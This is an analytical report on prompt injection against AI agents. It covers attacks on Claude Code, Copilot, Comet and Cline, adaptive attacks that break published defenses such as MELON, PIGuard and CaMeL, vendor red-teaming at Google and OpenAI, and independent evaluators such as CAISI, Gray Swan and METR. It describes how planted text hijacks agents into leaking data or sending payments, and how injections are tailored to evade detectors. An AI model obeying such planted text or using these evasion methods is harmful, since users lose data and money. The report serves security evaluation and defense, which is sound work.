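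Rehberger ran three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded three, three and four times, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. These samples are small, and three successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger didn't present his figures as a general rate.

Anthropic told him that the behaviour was as designed. In his paraphrase of the reply, auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and real protection has to come from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network connections.

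That is a reasonable position, but it does not fit well with how Anthropic had presented auto mode a few weeks earlier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that the feature matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. In one test, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Anthropic also hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

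The finding of zero successful attacks and Rehberger's result can both be right, because his attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios. Running each scenario ten times shows how reliably the agent resists that scenario, but doesn't test new kinds of attack. Even if the 72 had been a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with about 4% of attacks working, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

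Rehberger's attack may not count as prompt injection. Willison first called it prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that the agent never follows an instruction from the website. The attacker arranges the files so that a sensible step by the agent runs the wrong code. A test made up of planted instructions would not cover this attack, however many scenarios it had.

On 1 September, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that no longer automatically approves three kinds of risky action, unless the user's settings mark them as expected. It also asks before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Crosley points out that nothing in the release notes suggests these changes would have stopped Rehberger.

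### Closing an exit or curing the model

Many fixes for attacks that steal data block the route the data took, but they don't make the model less likely to follow planted instructions.

Willison describes a case from July 2026 in which Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude's chat product to leak the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had limited the product's web tool to certain addresses, which was meant to stop an attacker's page from making Claude put private data in an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and Claude spelled out the user's details through the links it chose on Paul's site. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw. Claude might still be fooled by a site like Paul's, but it can no longer leak data that way.

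Attackers will probably find other ways to get data out, because a useful product has to trust some outside services. In January 2026, the email app Superhuman leaked messages through Google Forms, which was on a site the app trusted. The same month, researchers got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

Removing an agent's ability to send data out is still worthwhile because it stops data theft. The theft depends on that ability, along with access to private data and exposure to untrusted text. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing requests. OpenAI warns that planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers while the mode is on.

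Blocking the routes by which data can leave a system does not stop attacks that change information instead of stealing it. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot in Microsoft Word alter whatever the user was drafting and copy the instructions into the new document. Anyone who later used that document as a source could spread them further. Three years earlier, Greshake and colleagues had built a mock email assistant that spread an attack in much the same way. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack by then.

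### Are the attacks staged?

In these staged attacks, the researcher plays both the attacker and the victim. This protects other people, and the product's failure is still real. A stronger reason for scepticism is that the people who find these attacks often have something to sell. Aim and Varonis are security companies, and Brave competes with Perplexity. Microsoft's patches confirm that the leaks in the two Copilot cases were real, but the evidence that Perplexity's fixes fell short comes mainly from Brave.

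Some attacks also depend on unlikely conditions. EchoLeak works only if the employee asks a question that brings up the attacker's email. Ravia and his colleagues made this more likely by covering many common workplace topics in one long email, but he gives no figure for how often it worked. Such a condition protects people less when the attacker can easily try again. If one recipient in a thousand asked the right question, emailing 10,000 people would still produce about ten victims.

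Other conditions are harder for an attacker to meet. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on agents, which research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In one of them, the security firm Manifold faked a click to make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar, without planting any text. But the attacker must first get each victim to install a malicious browser extension.

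A more serious problem with demonstrations is that researchers rarely publish the attacks that fail. Fernando Irarrázaval published the results of one experiment in which every attack failed. He invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison takes this as a sign that training has made models much harder to attack, though he wouldn't rely on it where an attack could do irreversible damage. Someone who had read only about EchoLeak and Comet would probably have expected the assistant to reveal the secret quickly.

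Most of these attacks have no known victims, but they may still be practical. Adnan Khan showed that text in a public bug report could take over an agent used by the makers of Cline, a coding tool, and lead to the theft of the credentials they use to publish new versions. The makers were slow to act on his findings, and an unknown attacker exploited the weakness to publish an altered version of the tool.

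## Adaptive attacks on published defenses

Researchers also attack one another's defenses. One group publishes a filter or a training method and reports a low attack success rate. Another group then designs attacks against that defense and measures the rate again. The second rate is usually much higher. A few defenses have kept it low, mostly by limiting what the agent can do.

### Why developers overrate their own defenses

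People who propose a defense normally choose the attacks they test it on, so they can get a flattering result even when acting in good faith. Nasr and colleagues describe two common shortcuts. Some developers reuse attack strings from earlier work, which were effective against older models. Others run a general-purpose attack program on a small budget. Neither attack is adapted to the defense. Adapting the attack can make a large difference. In CAISI's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

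Developers also have a reason to stop testing their defenses too early. If an attack works, they improve the defense and test again. If it fails, they have a publishable result, and looking for a better attack could only undermine it. But a failed attack proves little about the defense, since a different one might have worked.

Adaptive attacks had already broken defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In 2018, many defenses that had looked strong against fixed attacks failed when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted their attacks to them. Ma and colleagues, who recount this history, add that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses in 2020. The developers of those thirteen had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but these were evidently too weak.

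Testing a defense is harder for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can change an image by tiny amounts and follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change increases the classifier's error the most. A short program that does this beats any human. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because a word is either replaced or it isn't. The best-known gradient method for text, GCG, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a string of only 20 tokens, and skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. Developers therefore can't test a defense convincingly just by running a standard program.

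### Eight defenses on two small models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) matched an attack to each of eight defenses, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and extra training, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the defense, and mostly used versions of GCG. Against a detector, for example, the attack searched for a string that would both make the agent call the attacker's tool and make the detector classify the text as harmless.

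"Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents" tested 100 cases from InjecAgent on agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but 1% of the optimized attacks aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

These results don't show how much protection the defenses still gave. On Llama3-8B, the original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time without a defense, so the optimized strings must have been much stronger against the model itself as well as the defenses. A fair comparison would also test the optimized attack on the undefended model. The models were also small, and an attacker doesn't normally have access to a commercial model's internals.

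### Twelve defenses and a contest

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, released a larger study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defenses, two designed against jailbreaks and ten that they tested on prompt injection. Their attacks all repeat the same loop: propose some texts, score how well each one does, keep the best, and use those to propose more. They used four kinds of search:

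- Gradient methods use the model's internals to choose which tokens to swap. The researchers found these unreliable and used them on only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that come closer to success.
- Evolutionary search has one language model rewrite promising texts while another rates the results from 1 to 10.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text and try again.

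For each defense, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the twelve defenses, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand because the attacking programs sometimes found ways to score well without succeeding.

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The evolutionary search raised the success rate to 96%. StruQ, another training defense, failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. The texts that beat these trained models often imitated messages from the system's developer. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only training that generated new attacks along the way gave real resistance.

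The table gives their results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rates cover 80 AgentDojo cases, and the query counts include only cases where the search succeeded.

| Defense | User tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
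| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Several of these defenses were weak even against static attacks. Spotlighting lowered the success rate of those attacks only from 30% to 28% on this model, so there was little protection for an adaptive attack to remove. PIGuard did best against the search, but the agent completed barely half as many tasks with it as without it.

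The model also mattered. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defense. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search budget would raise these rates, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This overstates the advantage of an individual human attacker, because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

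### MELON and the value of secrecy

MELON is a defense that depends partly on what the attacker doesn't know. It runs the agent once normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results from the first run. An agent that is only summarizing has no reason to send money, so if it tries to make the same payment in both runs, the instruction probably came from the tool results, and MELON raises an alarm.

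MELON works only if planted text has the same effect in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search got past MELON in 76% of cases without any information about it, by chance finding texts that worked only in the real run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacking model full knowledge of the MELON paper and its code. The model soon wrote texts whose instructions depended on which task the agent was doing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

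Secrecy would therefore have prevented about a fifth of the successful attacks, but an attacker who knew nothing about the defense would still have succeeded three times out of four. That is some protection, and a vendor has no duty to explain its filters to criminals, but secrecy is unreliable. Staff can take knowledge of a design to new jobs, and an attacker can often work it out by experimenting with the product. Replacing an exposed design also takes much longer than replacing a stolen password, which takes minutes.

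Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to an 1883 essay on military cryptography by Auguste Kerckhoffs. Nasr and colleagues apply it to language models. If the attacker in a test doesn't know how the defense works, the result depends partly on the defense being secret, and nobody can say how long it will stay secret. MELON's developers had published its design, so real attackers could learn how it worked.

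More information doesn't always help an attacking program, though. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacking program the reasons each attempt against PIGuard had failed and the filter's scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. Its new texts were aimed at getting past the filter and were worse at persuading the agent. This weakness in the program doesn't mean that informed attackers are less dangerous, because a person could ignore the extra information. Testers who want to know the worst case should run the attack with and without this information and report the higher rate.

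### Does "broken" mean "useless"?

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken, and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of computers could beat it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a vendor that claims to have solved prompt injection. A small firm deciding whether to install a free filter also needs to know how hard the filter is to break, because many of the firm's potential attackers will not spend a day trying.

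The contest offers some evidence that a broken defense can still reduce risk. In the scenario used to test MELON, the success rate of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode was 11.1% without the defense and 0.4% with it. But MELON made little difference with GPT-5, and submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. The participants varied in skill and effort, so these rates are only rough guides.

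The search in Nasr and colleagues' study also used feedback that real attackers often lack, namely the agent's responses and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score. It could make up to 800 queries per case, although it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. An attacker with their own subscription to a product can practice that many times, but one who has to email the victim for each attempt can't, and learns nothing from most failures.

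In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues assume an attacker closer to this second kind, who plants one text that has to work for many different user requests. The attacker doesn't know the requests or which defense is running, and learns only how many times the attack succeeded, as a thief could by counting the payments that arrive. In each of six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro is given the best attempts so far, proposes reasons why they worked or failed, and writes a new one.

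With this attacker, the success rate against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 4.6%, far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cases, the models and the way the filter was installed also differed, so the attacker's resources don't explain the whole gap. More rounds alone would probably not close it. On GPT-4o-mini, going from six rounds to twelve raised the rate only from 28.0% to 30.8%.

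In one successful attack on PIGuard, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker rewrote the bill to list a small fee and a new account to pay. No sentence in the bill read like a command to an AI, so the filter let it through and the agent paid the attacker. A stricter filter could block such text only by also blocking many real bills.

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker tries repeatedly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, reports that attacks on GPT-5 worked about 5% of the time. But when the researchers generated four attacks independently and ran each six times, at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal. Each attack was designed to work across many tasks and took about 2.4 hours to generate. The success rate was 0.4% when GPT-5-mini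 wrote the attacks and 4.7% when GPT-5 did, so attackers will get more for the same money as the models anyone can rent improve.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how much repeated attempts raise the success rate of attacks on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, such as scoring a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker saw the result of each failed attempt and had up to 15 rounds, while the defender started afresh each round. Between the first round and the 15th, the success rate rose from 0% to 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, from 0% to 9.5% against GPT-5.4, and from 1.0% to 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

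Repetition alone might explain much of that rise. Zero successes in 315 first rounds is consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%, which would give about 13% over 15 independent tries. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that had the same number of tries but could not see earlier ones won none. At least in those scenarios, learning from earlier attempts mattered more than the number of tries. The agents in this benchmark could only write text, so the rates may not carry over to agents that use tools.

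The same study found that even a prompting defense can help against an adaptive attacker. The researchers added one paragraph telling the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios where the attacker faked authority, for example by forging an update to a reviewer's score, they fell from 23 out of 90 to none. In a scenario about protecting a password, the paragraph made no difference.

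A broken defense can still be useful if its protection outweighs any loss in the agent's usefulness. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer of protection because they can stop unsophisticated attacks, but their figures only partly support this. PromptGuard barely reduced the static attack's success rate, though the agent remained useful. PIGuard stopped that attack completely but made the agent fail at many ordinary tasks.

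Choosing a resistant model may be better than adding a defense. In AutoDojo, adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, and the model completed 70% of user tasks. Adding PIGuard lowered the attack success rate to 0.8% and the task completion rate to 47%. Few firms would accept that trade-off unless a single successful attack could ruin them.

### Defenses that limit actions

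Nasr and colleagues left system-level designs such as CaMeL out of the twelve defenses they attacked because their attacks could hardly have succeeded against such designs in most of the chosen cases. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, CaMeL uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program listing the steps to take. The other reads outside text, such as an email, but can't change those steps, so an attacker who completely fools it still can't add a payment to the plan. Ordinary software tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before any tool runs.

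AutoDojo tested three other system-level defenses alongside CaMeL. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may use and how, and a program enforces them. DRIFT plans the steps in advance and uses a language model to judge any departures from the plan. ROPE blocks sensitive values, such as an account number, unless they come from the user. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases.

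| Defense | User tasks completed without attacks | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent (system-level) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT (system-level) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE (system-level) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
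| CaMeL (system-level) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some adaptive rates are lower than the static ones because Ma and colleagues required the program to produce a new text, even where an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the safer estimate. All four system-level defenses kept that higher rate below 10%, and none of the filters did.

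CaMeL was the most secure defense, but it also reduced task completion the most. The size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the model. CaMeL's designers reported that OpenAI's o3 completed 84% of tasks without it and 77% with it. In AutoDojo, completion fell from 77% to 53% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini. ROPE offers a much better balance of security and task completion in the table, but Ma and some of the other researchers behind AutoDojo also developed ROPE. Adaptive evaluation is supposed to correct for developers testing their own defenses, so ROPE still needs a test by someone else.

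*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The adaptive attack targeted the language model that writes Progent's rules, disguising the harmful action as a routine step that it should allow. Without a defense, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. Progent also reduced the agent's task completion rate under attack from 45% to about 26% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

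This evidence is encouraging but limited. In one of the three environments, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, so the result comes from the other two. The researchers tried only one attack template, and they suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. They work for LaunchSafe, a security firm that builds products on this kind of defense, but they acknowledge these limits and say that a stronger attack might succeed.

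System-level defenses also do worse outside the tasks they suit. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require more replanning, agents with Progent completed fewer than 7% of tasks. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive policies for each environment. On INFUSE's command-line tasks, neither Progent nor a simplified version of CaMeL measurably improved security, though the benchmark's developers caution that this result applies to their own adaptations of the defenses. One likely reason is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so restricting which tools the agent may use prevents very little.

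*Learning to Inject* (2026) objects more broadly that fixing the plan in advance gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. This is clearly right for jobs where an email has to influence what the agent does, such as adding a meeting to a calendar only if the email is a meeting request.

Even when its policies are correct, CaMeL leaves some attacks open. Narisetty and colleagues point out that it doesn't try to stop planted text from producing a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers showed that information can leak indirectly, for instance through whether an error occurs. When untrusted text has to influence an important action, CaMeL asks the user to approve the action, but people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

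## What independent evaluators supply that vendors' own red teams do not

Vendors' own red teams have information and computing power that outsiders lack, but they work for the company whose product they test, and that company decides what the public is told about the results. Few independent evaluators are entirely free of the vendor's influence either.

### Four parts of independence

An evaluator's independence from a vendor depends on four things:

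- Choice of tests: who decides which model or product to attack, and how?
- Access: who lets the evaluator in, and who can end the arrangement?
- Money: who pays for the work?
- Publication: who can block, cut or delay the results?

A vendor that chooses the tests can avoid the ones its product would fail. If the vendor grants access or pays for the evaluation, evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. And if the vendor controls publication, it can keep customers from learning about any weaknesses that outside evaluators find.

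Perplexity controlled none of these when Chaikin and Sahib attacked its Comet browser, but their employer, Brave, sells a rival browser and had an interest in making Comet look bad. Evaluators who are independent of the vendor can therefore still have a stake in the result.

### What a vendor's own team can do

Google DeepMind has disclosed unusual detail about its internal testing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks that the company runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Outsiders normally can't test a version until it is released.

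In one of Google's tests, a user's passport number has come up earlier in a conversation with Gemini, and the user asks for a summary of their last email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a correct tool call that sends the passport number to the attacker's address. A real attacker wouldn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so the researchers developed each attack text on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on another.

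The attack texts came from three search methods. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps the ones that make the theft more probable. Actor-Critic uses one language model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements, guided by the same probabilities. TAP also uses language models to write and select attacks, but it relies only on Gemini's ordinary output. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defenses, a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to make.

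The researchers then turned successful attacks into thousands of variants and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them. They trained on attacks that used the email tool and left out those that used the calendar tool, to see whether the training would carry over. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had stopped there. They reran the searches against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best attack text each method found.

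| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training almost eliminated the attacks that rely on random tokens, but it barely helped against TAP when the attack came through the calendar. Adding a warning at the end of the prompt not to expose private information cut TAP's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%, but such a warning also hinders users who want to share something private. All these tests used the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

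OpenAI makes a broader case for internal testing. Its agent in the Atlas browser can click and type on websites as the user would. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections for this agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model can try it in a simulator and read a full record of the agent's actions and its reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

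The attacking model found attacks that unfold over dozens of steps. In one, a planted email tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the letter. OpenAI says some of the attack strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It can also look for real attacks across its user base and feed them into the same process.

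The vendor's clearest advantage is that it can fix the flaws it finds, since an outsider who finds an attack can only report it and wait. Internal signals may matter less than OpenAI suggests. In Google's tests, TAP did best overall and usually needed the fewest queries, although it used only output that a customer could see. An agent's private reasoning may be more useful to an attacker than probabilities are, but OpenAI published no comparison. It also gave no success rates, so readers can't tell how much safer the update made Atlas.

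### Comparing DeepSeek with American models

Google's tests covered only Gemini, and OpenAI's covered only its own agent. A customer choosing between vendors needs results from the same test on several models. Vendors could run such tests, but few people would trust a ranking made by one of the companies being ranked.

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some private. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

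That is a large difference, but CAISI's announcement gives only the ratio. Success rates of 5% and 60% would fit that ratio, as would 0.5% and 6%. A firm might reasonably accept a 6% rate for an agent that can only read public web pages, but a 60% rate would rule the model out for almost any use.

DeepSeek had no control over CAISI's work, but the US government did and had a stake in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates".

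CAISI's later work suggests that politics didn't dictate the findings. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model and includes a private test of agents that handle email, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks with four attacker goals, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. An agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to publish that result. CAISI also ran an automated attacker that adapted to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. The adaptive test is weak evidence because it covered only one attacker goal and five runs.

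CAISI also tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. It used the American models through their vendors' services, with the usual safeguards on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any protection that their developers' services might add, and it acknowledges that this could affect the security results. Its figures therefore apply better to a firm that downloads GLM-5.2 than to one that uses it through Z.ai's service.

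### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena compared more vendors than CAISI did. In this competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios but excluded four, used in a trial round, from the main results. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the reply.

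Dziemian and colleagues report overall attack success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Gemini did worst as a computer-use agent, working from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

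Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi K2. Customers couldn't have learned this from Google's paper, which reported on email and calendar attacks against a smaller Gemini model. They also couldn't have guessed it from the models' general ability, because both scored about 85% on a difficult science test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparisons like this can help users judge the risks of the models they might adopt.

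The ranking covers models, though, rather than the products people use. The organizers asked vendors to switch off the filters that some run by default, so a vendor with a weak model and a good filter would look worse in the Arena than in practice. Most models ran without step-by-step reasoning, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause, which a real attacker would have to work out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

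The ranking is also dated, since all 13 models are from 2025. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, Gemini 3 Pro resisted far more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announces plans for quarterly rounds with new scenarios and the latest models. Customers need those rounds more than further analysis of the first one.

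### Missing tests and unwelcome results

Independent evaluators can run tests that a vendor has left out. Z.ai reported no agent-security results for GLM-5.2, so without outside tests its customers would have had none. Vendors can also stop reporting a test whenever they like, as xAI did with AgentDojo starting with Grok 4.6. xAI may have had a good reason, but an outside evaluator with a fixed set of tests would still have produced a score.

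A vendor can mislead by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if every score is accurate. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one shared benchmark, so the gap came mostly from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek had picked the ones in its report, while CAISI had committed to its list before seeing any results. This comparison measured general ability, but a vendor could choose its prompt injection tests in the same way.

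Vendors sometimes publish bad news about themselves. Google reported that the success rate of attacks on Gemini had fallen from 92% to 18%, but it also published the 94.6% figure, which it could have left out. In the study of twelve defenses by Nasr and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, the search succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case. At least six people worked on both that study and Google's internal one.

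Still, Shi and colleagues tested many more tools and attacker goals than they reported. They say the published email and calendar results are representative, which may well be true, but nobody outside Google can check. OpenAI gives readers even less information for judging how typical its results are.

Outsiders can also check whether a fix worked, as Brave did with Comet. A vendor's red team may run the same check, but customers benefit only if the check leads to a better fix or a public warning.

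### Evaluators with ties to vendors

The Arena depended on vendors in several ways. The UK AI Security Institute and AI companies sponsored it. Anthropic, whose model came first, proposed the competition and commented on its design. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, but none from Google, whose model came last.

There is good evidence against favoritism, although that pattern looks suspicious. Each participant saw the models under random names, so nobody could deliberately go easy on Claude. CAISI contributed to the analysis methods. Meta had eleven co-authors, more than any other AI company, yet the paper counts Meta's injection-resistant model, SecAlign 70B, among the open models it describes as generally less robust.

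Anthropic has used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, to evaluate its models. A company that has practiced against a tester's methods may do better in that tester's competition without anyone cheating. Some of the improvement would be real security, and some might be familiarity with one style of attack. Gray Swan also sells testing and monitoring to companies that use agents, and Dziemian's announcement ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Gray Swan therefore benefits from alarming results as well as from good relations with AI companies.

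Papers by vendors' staff depend on vendors for money, and probably for permission to publish. This matters less for Nasr and colleagues, because they attacked published defenses and described their methods, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat the attacks. Others can repeat only part of the Arena, because its organizers withheld nearly all of the attack strings.

Testers whose results appear in a vendor's own announcement or system card (the report published with a new model) are in a weaker position. Anthropic, for example, hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode and announced the result itself. Such testers add skill and labor, and their results may be accurate, but the vendor can leave out a result it dislikes.

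### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has given much deeper access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had already started to give the team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools.

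METR does well on financial independence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of the models, for an assessment its staff carried out there from August to October. METR also announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can risk losing any one company's goodwill.

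An independent evaluator may have limited control over what it publishes. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

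METR has used its freedom to disagree with a vendor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff for the job and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

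The objection about access is correct, because Anthropic granted METR access and can withdraw it. But an evaluator can be useful without authority over a company as long as it can publish its disagreements, as METR did in its November review. That disagreement was mild, though, and nobody yet knows what would happen if METR found something that could seriously damage Anthropic's business.

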